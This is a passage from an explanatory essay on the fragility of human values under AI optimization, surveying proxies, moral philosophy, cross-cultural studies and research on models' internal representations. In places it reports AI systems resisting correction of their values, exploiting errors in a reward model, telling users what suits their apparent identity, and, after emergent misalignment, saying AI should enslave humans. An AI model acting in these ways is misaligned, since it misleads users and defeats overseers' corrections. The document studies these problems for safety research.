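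Moderate errors in the proxy do little harm here because each extra unit of happiness is harder to produce than the last. The result can be very different if the difficulty doesn't increase. Suppose people can have any mixture of happiness (x) and beauty (y) that adds up to 10, and that true value is √x + √y, so people care less about each additional unit. The best state has 5 units of each and is worth 4.47. A proxy of 1.01x + y gives the two features almost equal weight, but an AI that maximizes it will choose 10 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worth only 3.16. Although the weights are nearly right, the proxy assigns the tenth unit of happiness the same value as the first.

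A complete list does give people some protection. In Neth's example, the worst possible state has no happiness and no beauty, so no proxy that rises with both could lead there. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy with a complete list can drive true value to its absolute minimum only if some possible state, compared with any other, has more of at least one feature and less of at least one other. They consider this possible but "not terribly natural".

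### Other people's values

If slightly wrong values would ruin the future, other people's values might ruin it too. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith observes that the usual argument for fragility, which relies on the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, could apply to the utility functions of two people just as well as to those of a person and an AI. Nobody has shown that people are similar enough to escape the problem.

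AI safety researchers often use the example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether most people would be "paperclippers" from one another's point of view if they became superintelligent and acquired complete power. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first powerful AIs to have a tangle of drives, and thinks that what they end up valuing will depend on the details of how they resolve conflicts among those drives. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem to be tangled in much the same way. If people's reflection is as unpredictable as AI's, the argument also gives each person a reason to distrust their own future self, because reading a different book or falling in love could change where their reflection leads.

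Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who rejects it must qualify the argument for fragility or add another premise, such as that most people's values would become sufficiently similar after reflection. He considers that premise a convenient empirical claim that still needs a defense.

The results about omitted and misweighted features suggest that differences between people's values would matter most when one person gives another's well-being no weight, and much less when he gives it too little. Suppose x is Bob's well-being and y is Sally's, under Neth's limit on resources. If Bob cares only about himself, his ideal world leaves Sally with nothing. If he cares about her half as much as himself, he chooses 3.74 for himself and 2.74 for her, while an equal division would give them 3.32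 each.

Many moral disagreements could work the same way. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while strict negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering, so their definition of value omits happiness. Carlsmith notes that the two groups have a lot in common, but a negative utilitarian with unlimited power might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith also imagines classical utilitarians dividing over slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure. Neither group would lose much under the other's rule if each thought the other's favorite pleasure was nearly as good as its own. But if each saw no value in the other's favorite, it would find a universe optimized by the other as worthless as one full of paperclips, even though the groups agree on almost everything else.

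Carlsmith concludes that much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent controls everything. People have never shared an exact utility function, and they live together partly because laws and rivals limit what any one of them can do, so he sees worries about AI as partly about the balance of power. One commenter on the essay adds that if every newcomer with different values made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. This is a good reason to doubt that different values are harmful in themselves, but it is less reassuring about AI systems powerful enough to ignore the laws and bargains that make newcomers tolerable. Carlsmith also warns that having many competing AIs wouldn't help people if none of the AIs cared about them and people had nothing to offer them.

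### Learned values and later corrections

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that the omissions would be as crude as those in Yudkowsky's examples. In *But Exactly How Complex and Fragile?* (2019), she points out that these examples involve someone writing a description of value by hand and forgetting an entire ingredient, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces will produce imperfect ones, but they usually look like faces. Grace expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to come similarly close. She thinks even a handwritten definition might be fairly good if a hundred people spent a hundred years looking for mistakes in it.

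One commenter objected that a maximizer would find and exploit errors in a learned model of morality, just as people can construct images that fool a trained classifier. A system that generates faces normally produces ones like those it has seen, but a search for the image that scores highest on a face detector may find a pattern no person would recognize as a face. Gao and colleagues also found in reward-model experiments that learned proxies fail when optimization goes too far. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about an AI that imitates good outcomes than about one that searches for the highest possible score.

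Grace also doubts that the first definition would be final. If an AI suddenly took over the world, people would be stuck with its mistakes. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could change them or build new ones, and the outcome would depend on whether corrections kept up with that growing influence. She notes that corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what people want, while laws and social pressure restrain them. She thinks an imperfectly aligned AI might even improve the balance. By the time people could no longer change the AI's values, those values might be good enough to produce a world people would consider wonderful, though not the best one imaginable.

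Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how corrections could work in their model. They define a feature's sensitivity as the amount of true value it adds for each unit of resources:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is true value and sᵢ is the amount of the feature. In Neth's example, with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the AI should move resources toward beauty. Under some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, they prove that designers can guide the AI to the best state by repeatedly giving it a new proxy based on the most and least sensitive features, provided the AI leaves all other features unchanged.

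Neth objects that this requires designers to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a less demanding strategy in which they only notice whether life is getting better or worse and stop the AI when it gets worse. They would stop it at a true value of 6.58, almost the highest possible, if the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and at 6 if it starts with 2 of each. But some harm is delayed, and changes the AI didn't cause can hide harm or produce false alarms.

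The AI also has to let people stop it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions parts of the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. But in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, she says that maximizing a utility function seems to give an agent an interest in controlling everything, at least for many such functions. That would include the people who might correct its definition of human values. An AI that maximized happiness alone would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to add beauty to its definition, because pursuing both would lead to less happiness.

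## Whether different minds converge on one concept of human values

Grace hopes that an AI could learn human values from examples, much as it learns faces. That hope would be better founded if every capable learner ended up with the same concept of human values. Designers could then find that concept inside an AI and make it the AI's goal without defining it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one mind's concept translates into another's, but it can't show that people and AI systems meet those conditions for anything as complicated as values. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether very different speakers could mean the same thing by "good". Studies of people in many countries and measurements of AI models also provide evidence about whether concepts of values converge.

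### Humans and Martians

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry.

Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts are largely independent of what anyone thinks, apply the same idea to "good". Richard Boyd proposed that a word refers to the property that regulates its use. A property regulates a word's use, roughly, when investigation, teaching and deference to experts tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Two physicists with very different theories of electrons can still be talking about the same particles, and on Boyd's view two people with very different moral theories can both be talking about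 goodness. "Good" would then have a definite referent long before anyone could define it.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that Boyd's view has the opposite result. In their example, after ideal reflection, all humans would accept a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while all Martians would accept one that forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. Different properties would then regulate the two species' moral words. If a human says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Martian says it is wrong, Boyd's view implies that both statements may be true. Similarly, two people from different countries may seem to disagree about whether "the president" is a crook when they mean different presidents.

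Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly the wrong result. If the two species met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about what to do. Horgan and Timmons had called a similar case Moral Twin Earth in earlier papers, and philosophers still use that name for the argument. They also suspect that humans differ from one another in the same way. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, for example, disagreed about whether a government may ever spend money on welfare. Both had thought about it very carefully, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have led them to agree.

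The argument shows that two groups can use a word for the same purpose, to settle what to do, but have different standards for applying it. An AI that had learned only the purpose would know that people try to do what is right, but not whether it is right to kill one person to save five. The argument doesn't prove that humans and Martians have no shared referent.

Some philosophers deny that the case is a problem for realists. *Moral Kombat*, for example, argues that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for one form of naturalism. The argument from this case also relies on the intuition that the human and the Martian really disagree, which many people may not share. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes experiments by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues that varied how far participants had to consider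 other perspectives. In one story, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby, and two individuals give opposite verdicts. When both individuals came from the participants' own culture, participants mostly thought that at least one must be mistaken. They were less sure if one belonged to an isolated tribe of warriors, and less sure still if one was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe.

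Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, similarly found that most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. If ordinary speakers think that a human and an alien can both be right, Boyd's account of "good" survives. But then an AI might also use "good" for something people don't care about without making a mistake.

### Properties that attract words

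One reply to Horgan and Timmons is that some properties are easier to refer to than others. David Lewis developed this idea in response to another of Putnam's arguments, that almost any word could refer to almost anything if descriptions alone determined reference. Suppose "grue" describes things that are green and first seen before the year 2100, or blue and not seen before then. Everything people have said about green things fits "grue" equally well, but they obviously mean green. Lewis thought this was because green is a more natural property than grue. Philosophers call such natural properties reference magnets, because they attract words whose use fits them only approximately.

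Mark van Roojen applied this to moral words in 2006. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, humans and Martians may both refer to it, and at least one species is wrong about it. Suppose human usage fits a consequentialist property C 90% of the time and a duty-based property D 80% of the time, and the figures are reversed for Martians. If C's naturalness is worth 20 extra points, C beats D by 110 to 80 for humans and by 100 to 90 for Martians, so both species mean C. If it is worth only 5 points, C still wins for humans but loses by 85 to 90 for Martians, so the two species mean different things. There is no agreed way to measure the naturalness of moral properties, so the reply shows only how a shared referent could exist.

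Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, agrees that "wrong" has an unusually stable referent but explains the stability differently, by combining a theory of how to interpret people with assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. An engineer couldn't use this explanation to find out what is wrong, because they would already need to know part of the answer.

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane thinks that even if different minds' moral terms referred to the same property, this wouldn't settle what to do. He supposes that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" refers to a different property. Someone who knew all the facts about both properties would still have to decide which to follow. Learning that one is more natural wouldn't help. In an example he borrows from Matti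 Eklund, two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favorites all happen to contain a certain chemical element. This makes that community's "tasty" more natural, but it doesn't mean that they have better taste in food.

The same objection applies to any plan to give an AI the most natural concept close to "good". Suppose the most natural property were the total amount of pleasure. The AI would then have a definite target, but it would replace the friendships and forests that people value with whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

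### Several natural concepts of human values

AI researchers call a concept natural if many different learners would form it. This definition is testable, but more than one concept of human values may meet it. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, presents this objection as a problem of having too many natural abstractions. People describe one another in several ways, each with its own basic concepts, and they call more than one of these concepts "human values". Steiner thinks that if any of them is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out most candidate concepts, but designers would need very carefully chosen examples to pick out the right one from the rest.

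Suppose an AI has separate concepts for what people choose, what they approve of and what they would defend in an argument. Designers show it 10,000 ordinary outcomes labeled good or bad, and each concept matches 9,900 of the labels, so the AI can't tell from the examples which concept the designers meant. A person who secretly enjoys gossip, disapproves of it and could defend it well would get a different future under each concept.

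One reply to Steiner is that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient methods of learning about the world favor it more strongly, or if efficient models of the world contain it in a simpler form. An AI would then mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster, so the existence of many others might not matter. In this reply, "ideal values" means the part of human values that people, if fully informed, would be happy for a powerful system to optimize. But its writer guesses that the most natural concept is the smallest set of hidden variables that explains ideal values, rather than ideal values themselves. A reader pointed out that this seems to concede Steiner's point, since an AI looking for the natural concept would learn something other than what people want optimized. The objection seems right unless the difference between that concept and ideal values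 is harmless.

The same writer elsewhere asked whether it might be harmless, because ideal values might lie in a broad region of similar values that are all safe to optimize. The wider this region, the less precisely designers would have to specify values. The answer depends on what "similar" means. If all the values in the region are close to ideal values for every possible outcome, Wentworth's limit on the loss applies. If they are close only for most outcomes, the region could include the proxies that Cross and colleagues describe, which are almost always right but give the worst outcome the highest score.

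Other critics doubt that learners share concepts at all. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any concept one system forms, someone could build another system that senses the same world differently and never forms it. For example, a system that couldn't detect color would have no concept of blue. Another commenter noted that nobody in 1600 had an exact concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although people had always lived with all three. These examples threaten the natural abstraction view less than they seem to, because an AI trained on human writing gets much the same evidence about people's values as a well-read person. But they suggest that convergence depends on the learner's evidence and interests as well as on the world.

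Even a natural concept of human values might be the wrong target. One reader wanted an AI to follow the reader's own values, arguing that human values as they occur in nature include favoring one's own group and condemning things out of disgust. Another replied that someone who built the first powerful AI on this principle would be taking over the world, and that a set of values everyone could accept would at least share influence. Both positions concern what the AI should aim at, and neither follows from which concept is easiest to learn.

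### Agreement and disagreement among people

If people from different cultures had nothing in common morally, an AI would have little hope of finding one concept behind their judgments. In fact they agree about a great deal. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperation:

- helping relatives
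- helping one's group
- returning favors
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

Of 962 such judgments, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

This is impressive evidence that people everywhere approve of the same things in ordinary life. However, the researchers looked only for judgments of these seven behaviors, so they could not have learned what else each society valued. They also didn't measure how much each behavior counted when it conflicted with another, so their findings would not help a judge choose between loyalty to her brother and a fair verdict.

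Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied such conflicts by giving 70,000 people in 42 countries three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five people. On average, 81% approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, 72% approved when that person's body was needed to stop the trolley on a looping track, and 51% approved of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Participants in every country ranked the three cases in this order, but approval rates for each case varied a lot between countries.

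An earlier online experiment by Awad and others, the Moral Machine, had a similar result. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Participants generally favored humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Since the participants were volunteers with internet access, they did not represent their countries, but a better sample would be unlikely to remove such large differences.

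In both experiments, people mostly agreed about which considerations matter but disagreed about how much each one matters. The examples of happiness and beauty showed that wrong weights can do little harm in some conditions and eliminate something people value in others. If people in two countries differ in how much priority they give the young, a hospital could follow either country's priorities and still be recognizable to people in both, but an AI that could choose the ages of everyone who will ever live might create worlds that people in one of the countries would hate.

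Some disagreements seem to persist even when people accept the same facts. Kaiping Peng and colleagues asked Chinese and American participants whether officials should frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would hurt or kill many people. The two groups gave different answers, and the researchers looked for a factual disagreement that might explain the difference but found none. However, after about two decades of such experiments, some philosophers have concluded that intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across cultures, and that several early reports of large differences were misleading.

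All this evidence concerns situations that participants could easily picture, such as a trolley about to kill five people, and none as strange as Carlsmith's galaxy-sized brain. People who agree about trolleys could disagree completely about whether to replace humanity with happier beings. Researchers could ask them, but their answers might be no more settled than the prices that students put on unfamiliar bets.

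### Whether AI models represent the world alike

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They suggested that as AI models improve, even models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. A model represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and items with similar lists are neighbors. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take n pictures with captions, find each picture's k nearest neighbors in the first model and each caption's k nearest neighbors in the second, and calculate the average overlap:

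overlap = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbors for item i. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models grew as the language models got better, reaching about 0.16 for the best ones. With 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbors, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The overlap was therefore far above chance, but more than four-fifths of the neighbors still differed.

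Researchers have since disagreed about what this shows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of their studies, finds that this is partly because they tested for different kinds of similarity between models. A strict test checks whether all the distances between items match in two models, while a much weaker one checks only whether the same items are neighbors in both. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis amounts to the claim that models will pass the strict test, but their evidence comes from the weak one.

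The dispute began with *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, a good match by luck becomes more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how similar the models appeared on random pairs. After the correction, agreement about neighbors remained significant, but agreement about the distances between neighbors did not survive, and the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared.

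Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself can produce this result. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether models converge on the same overall structure.

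*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the relations among items from the distances between them, at both small and large scales. One of its tests links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checks whether two models produce the same links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the apparent agreement across the whole structure mostly repeats the result of the weaker test, which compares only nearest neighbors.

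Another study found that agreement about neighbors falls sharply when researchers test more items but keep the number of neighbors fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest items being much closer together in a larger set. Two friends might agree on which ten songs out of a thousand are most like a favorite one, but disagree on which ten out of a million are. Agreement stays nearly constant when the number of neighbors grows in proportion to the set.

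*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a separate, philosophical objection. Similar representations may not reflect a single underlying reality, since models could also share accidental correlations. This matters less for the natural abstraction view, which needs only shared concepts. But even complete agreement about which pictures are alike would reveal little about values. Two models might both place wolves near dogs, but a strong optimizer needs to know how good it would be to live among creatures that resemble neither. Agreement about which examples are closest to each other can't settle that, because it doesn't show how far a strange new case is from the familiar ones.

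### Moral directions inside models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked directly for moral concepts in the OLMo language models, made by the research institute Ai2. It used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few categories such as care, fairness and sanctity. For each of six categories, the study found a direction in the models' internal numbers along which texts about that concern differ from neutral ones. The average cosine between pairs of directions was between 0.22 and 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The models formed these distinct but related concepts even though their training texts were not labeled with the theory's categories.

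The numbers give a rough idea of how much the concepts have in common. If every pair had a cosine of 0.22, the best single direction would capture

(1 + 5 × 0.22) / 6 = 0.35

or about 35% of the six directions combined, compared with about 17% if they were unrelated. So the models have something like a general sense of moral importance, but most of what they represent is specific to one concern. This fits the pluralists' view better than the idea of a single scale of goodness. The study also reports that poorly chosen neutral texts inflate the cosines. And since all the models belong to one family, it can't show whether models with different makers would form the same directions.

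A model can have moral concepts and still apply them inconsistently. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. It also cites studies in which models endorsed a principle and then contradicted it when judging a particular case, or changed their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Models' values may also lean toward those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, because so much of their training text is in English.

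*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested whether a model's morality is the same in every language. It used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged independently, and measurements of those speakers' values. Moral wording in a dilemma changed the models' verdicts differently across languages. The speakers' values had only scattered and inconsistent links to the verdicts, with no sign of a universal moral standard. If a single model doesn't apply one concept of right and wrong in both Chinese and English, it is hard to be confident that all minds converge on one. Most of the dilemmas were about everyday life, where convergence should be easiest to find.

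### Preferences that models state

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in "Utility Engineering", had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an endangered species. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. Larger models' choices fitted such a function better and were less often circular. Their preferences were also more alike, as one would expect if capable minds converged on the same values.

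But most people would not endorse the shared preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Two models that shared this preference would have converged, but not on human values as their developers understood them. The models had also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect shared evidence more than any tendency of minds in general.

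In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubt that such choices reveal stable preferences. They gave models survey questions about cultural values and found that small changes in format could greatly change the answers. A model's agreement with a culture on some questions poorly predicted its agreement on others. They also reexamined the comparison of lives from different countries, this time with a no-preference option. GPT-4o usually selected that option, and most of the apparent ranking disappeared.

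A forced choice has the same problem for a person. If Hana had to choose between (100, 0) and (0, 100) many times, an observer could fit a utility function to her choices, but this wouldn't show that she thought either country was better. Adding a "no preference" option doesn't prove that the model is impartial either, because developers train models to avoid saying that some lives are worth more than others. An AI agent that must decide where to send one ambulance can't choose "no preference", so the forced choices may still help predict what it would do. Both experiments used short descriptions of outcomes that people can understand, so neither could show whether models would agree about futures that nobody has described.

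### A general direction for bad behavior

Better evidence for a unified concept comes from an accidental finding. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, so the code alone wasn't responsible.

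The model seems to have already connected careless code with cruelty and contempt for people, so training it toward one also pushed it toward the others. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later found more direct evidence for this in a smaller model. They trained copies of it on different kinds of harmful advice and extracted a single direction from one misaligned copy. Removing that direction from other copies greatly reduced their misalignment, including in those trained on other kinds of bad advice.

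Yudkowsky, who had argued that a powerful AI might have some human values without others, said he hadn't predicted this and thought it might be very good news. If good things are linked inside a model, designers may be able to strengthen all of them at once. Training would then be less likely to leave out an entire value, as in his example of an AI that doesn't understand boredom.

But the opposite direction may not lead to the best possible future. The direction separates behavior that nearly everyone considers bad from the ordinary conduct of a helpful assistant, and a model could have learned it from the many stories in which villains are bad in every way at once. Those stories contain little information about how to choose between two good futures. On the shared track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, a rider on Alexander's train can tell which way it is going but not which line it is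 on. Similarly, someone who pushed the model as far as possible from villainy wouldn't know in advance what future that would lead to.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models had already solved part of the problem of specifying human values, and that earlier writers on AI safety should acknowledge it had been easier than they expected. Those writers had often stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people do. Barnett pointed out that anyone could now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, and that its answers were about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that this made AI safe.

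Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting it to care about them, since a model can predict perfectly what people would approve of while pursuing something else. Barnett answered that his point was about what designers could use, not what an AI would secretly understand. He argued that they now had a function they could consult, and that they could train another system to follow its recommendations.

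He is right that this is progress, and it counts against the idea that a machine could never grasp anything as complex as human values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further and argues that language models absorb people's values along with their knowledge, since both are implicit in the text they learn from. His example is shopping. People care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and many other things that they could never fully list or weigh, but a model can still give good advice about what to buy. He concludes that the real task is to make sure models apply the values they have learned.

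Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could calculate a complete utility function for the real world, because too many variables interact. He uses this to dismiss the fear of an AI that maximizes such a function. But the same argument implies that the values a model has absorbed don't form a utility function that is correct for every outcome. A model may give excellent advice about refrigerators and still misjudge which of a billion possible futures is best.

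Barnett's function would therefore be much more useful to a system that considers a few sensible plans than to one that searches for the highest score. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is a terrible one that a model mistakes for a wonderful one. If people ask the model to review ten plans of their own, there is about one chance in 10,000 that it will make this mistake. If an AI searches through ten million plans of the same kinds, it will find about a hundred such plans. A search designed to find high scores could find many more, as Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest.

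Using several models to judge a plan would help only if they made different mistakes. Models trained on the same text might all rate the same terrible plan highly, and their agreement would then give false confidence. If their ratings differed, the AI could treat the plan as one of the strange cases that Steiner wants it to avoid. The disagreement would be a useful warning even if none of the models contained a definition of human values that an optimizer could safely maximize.
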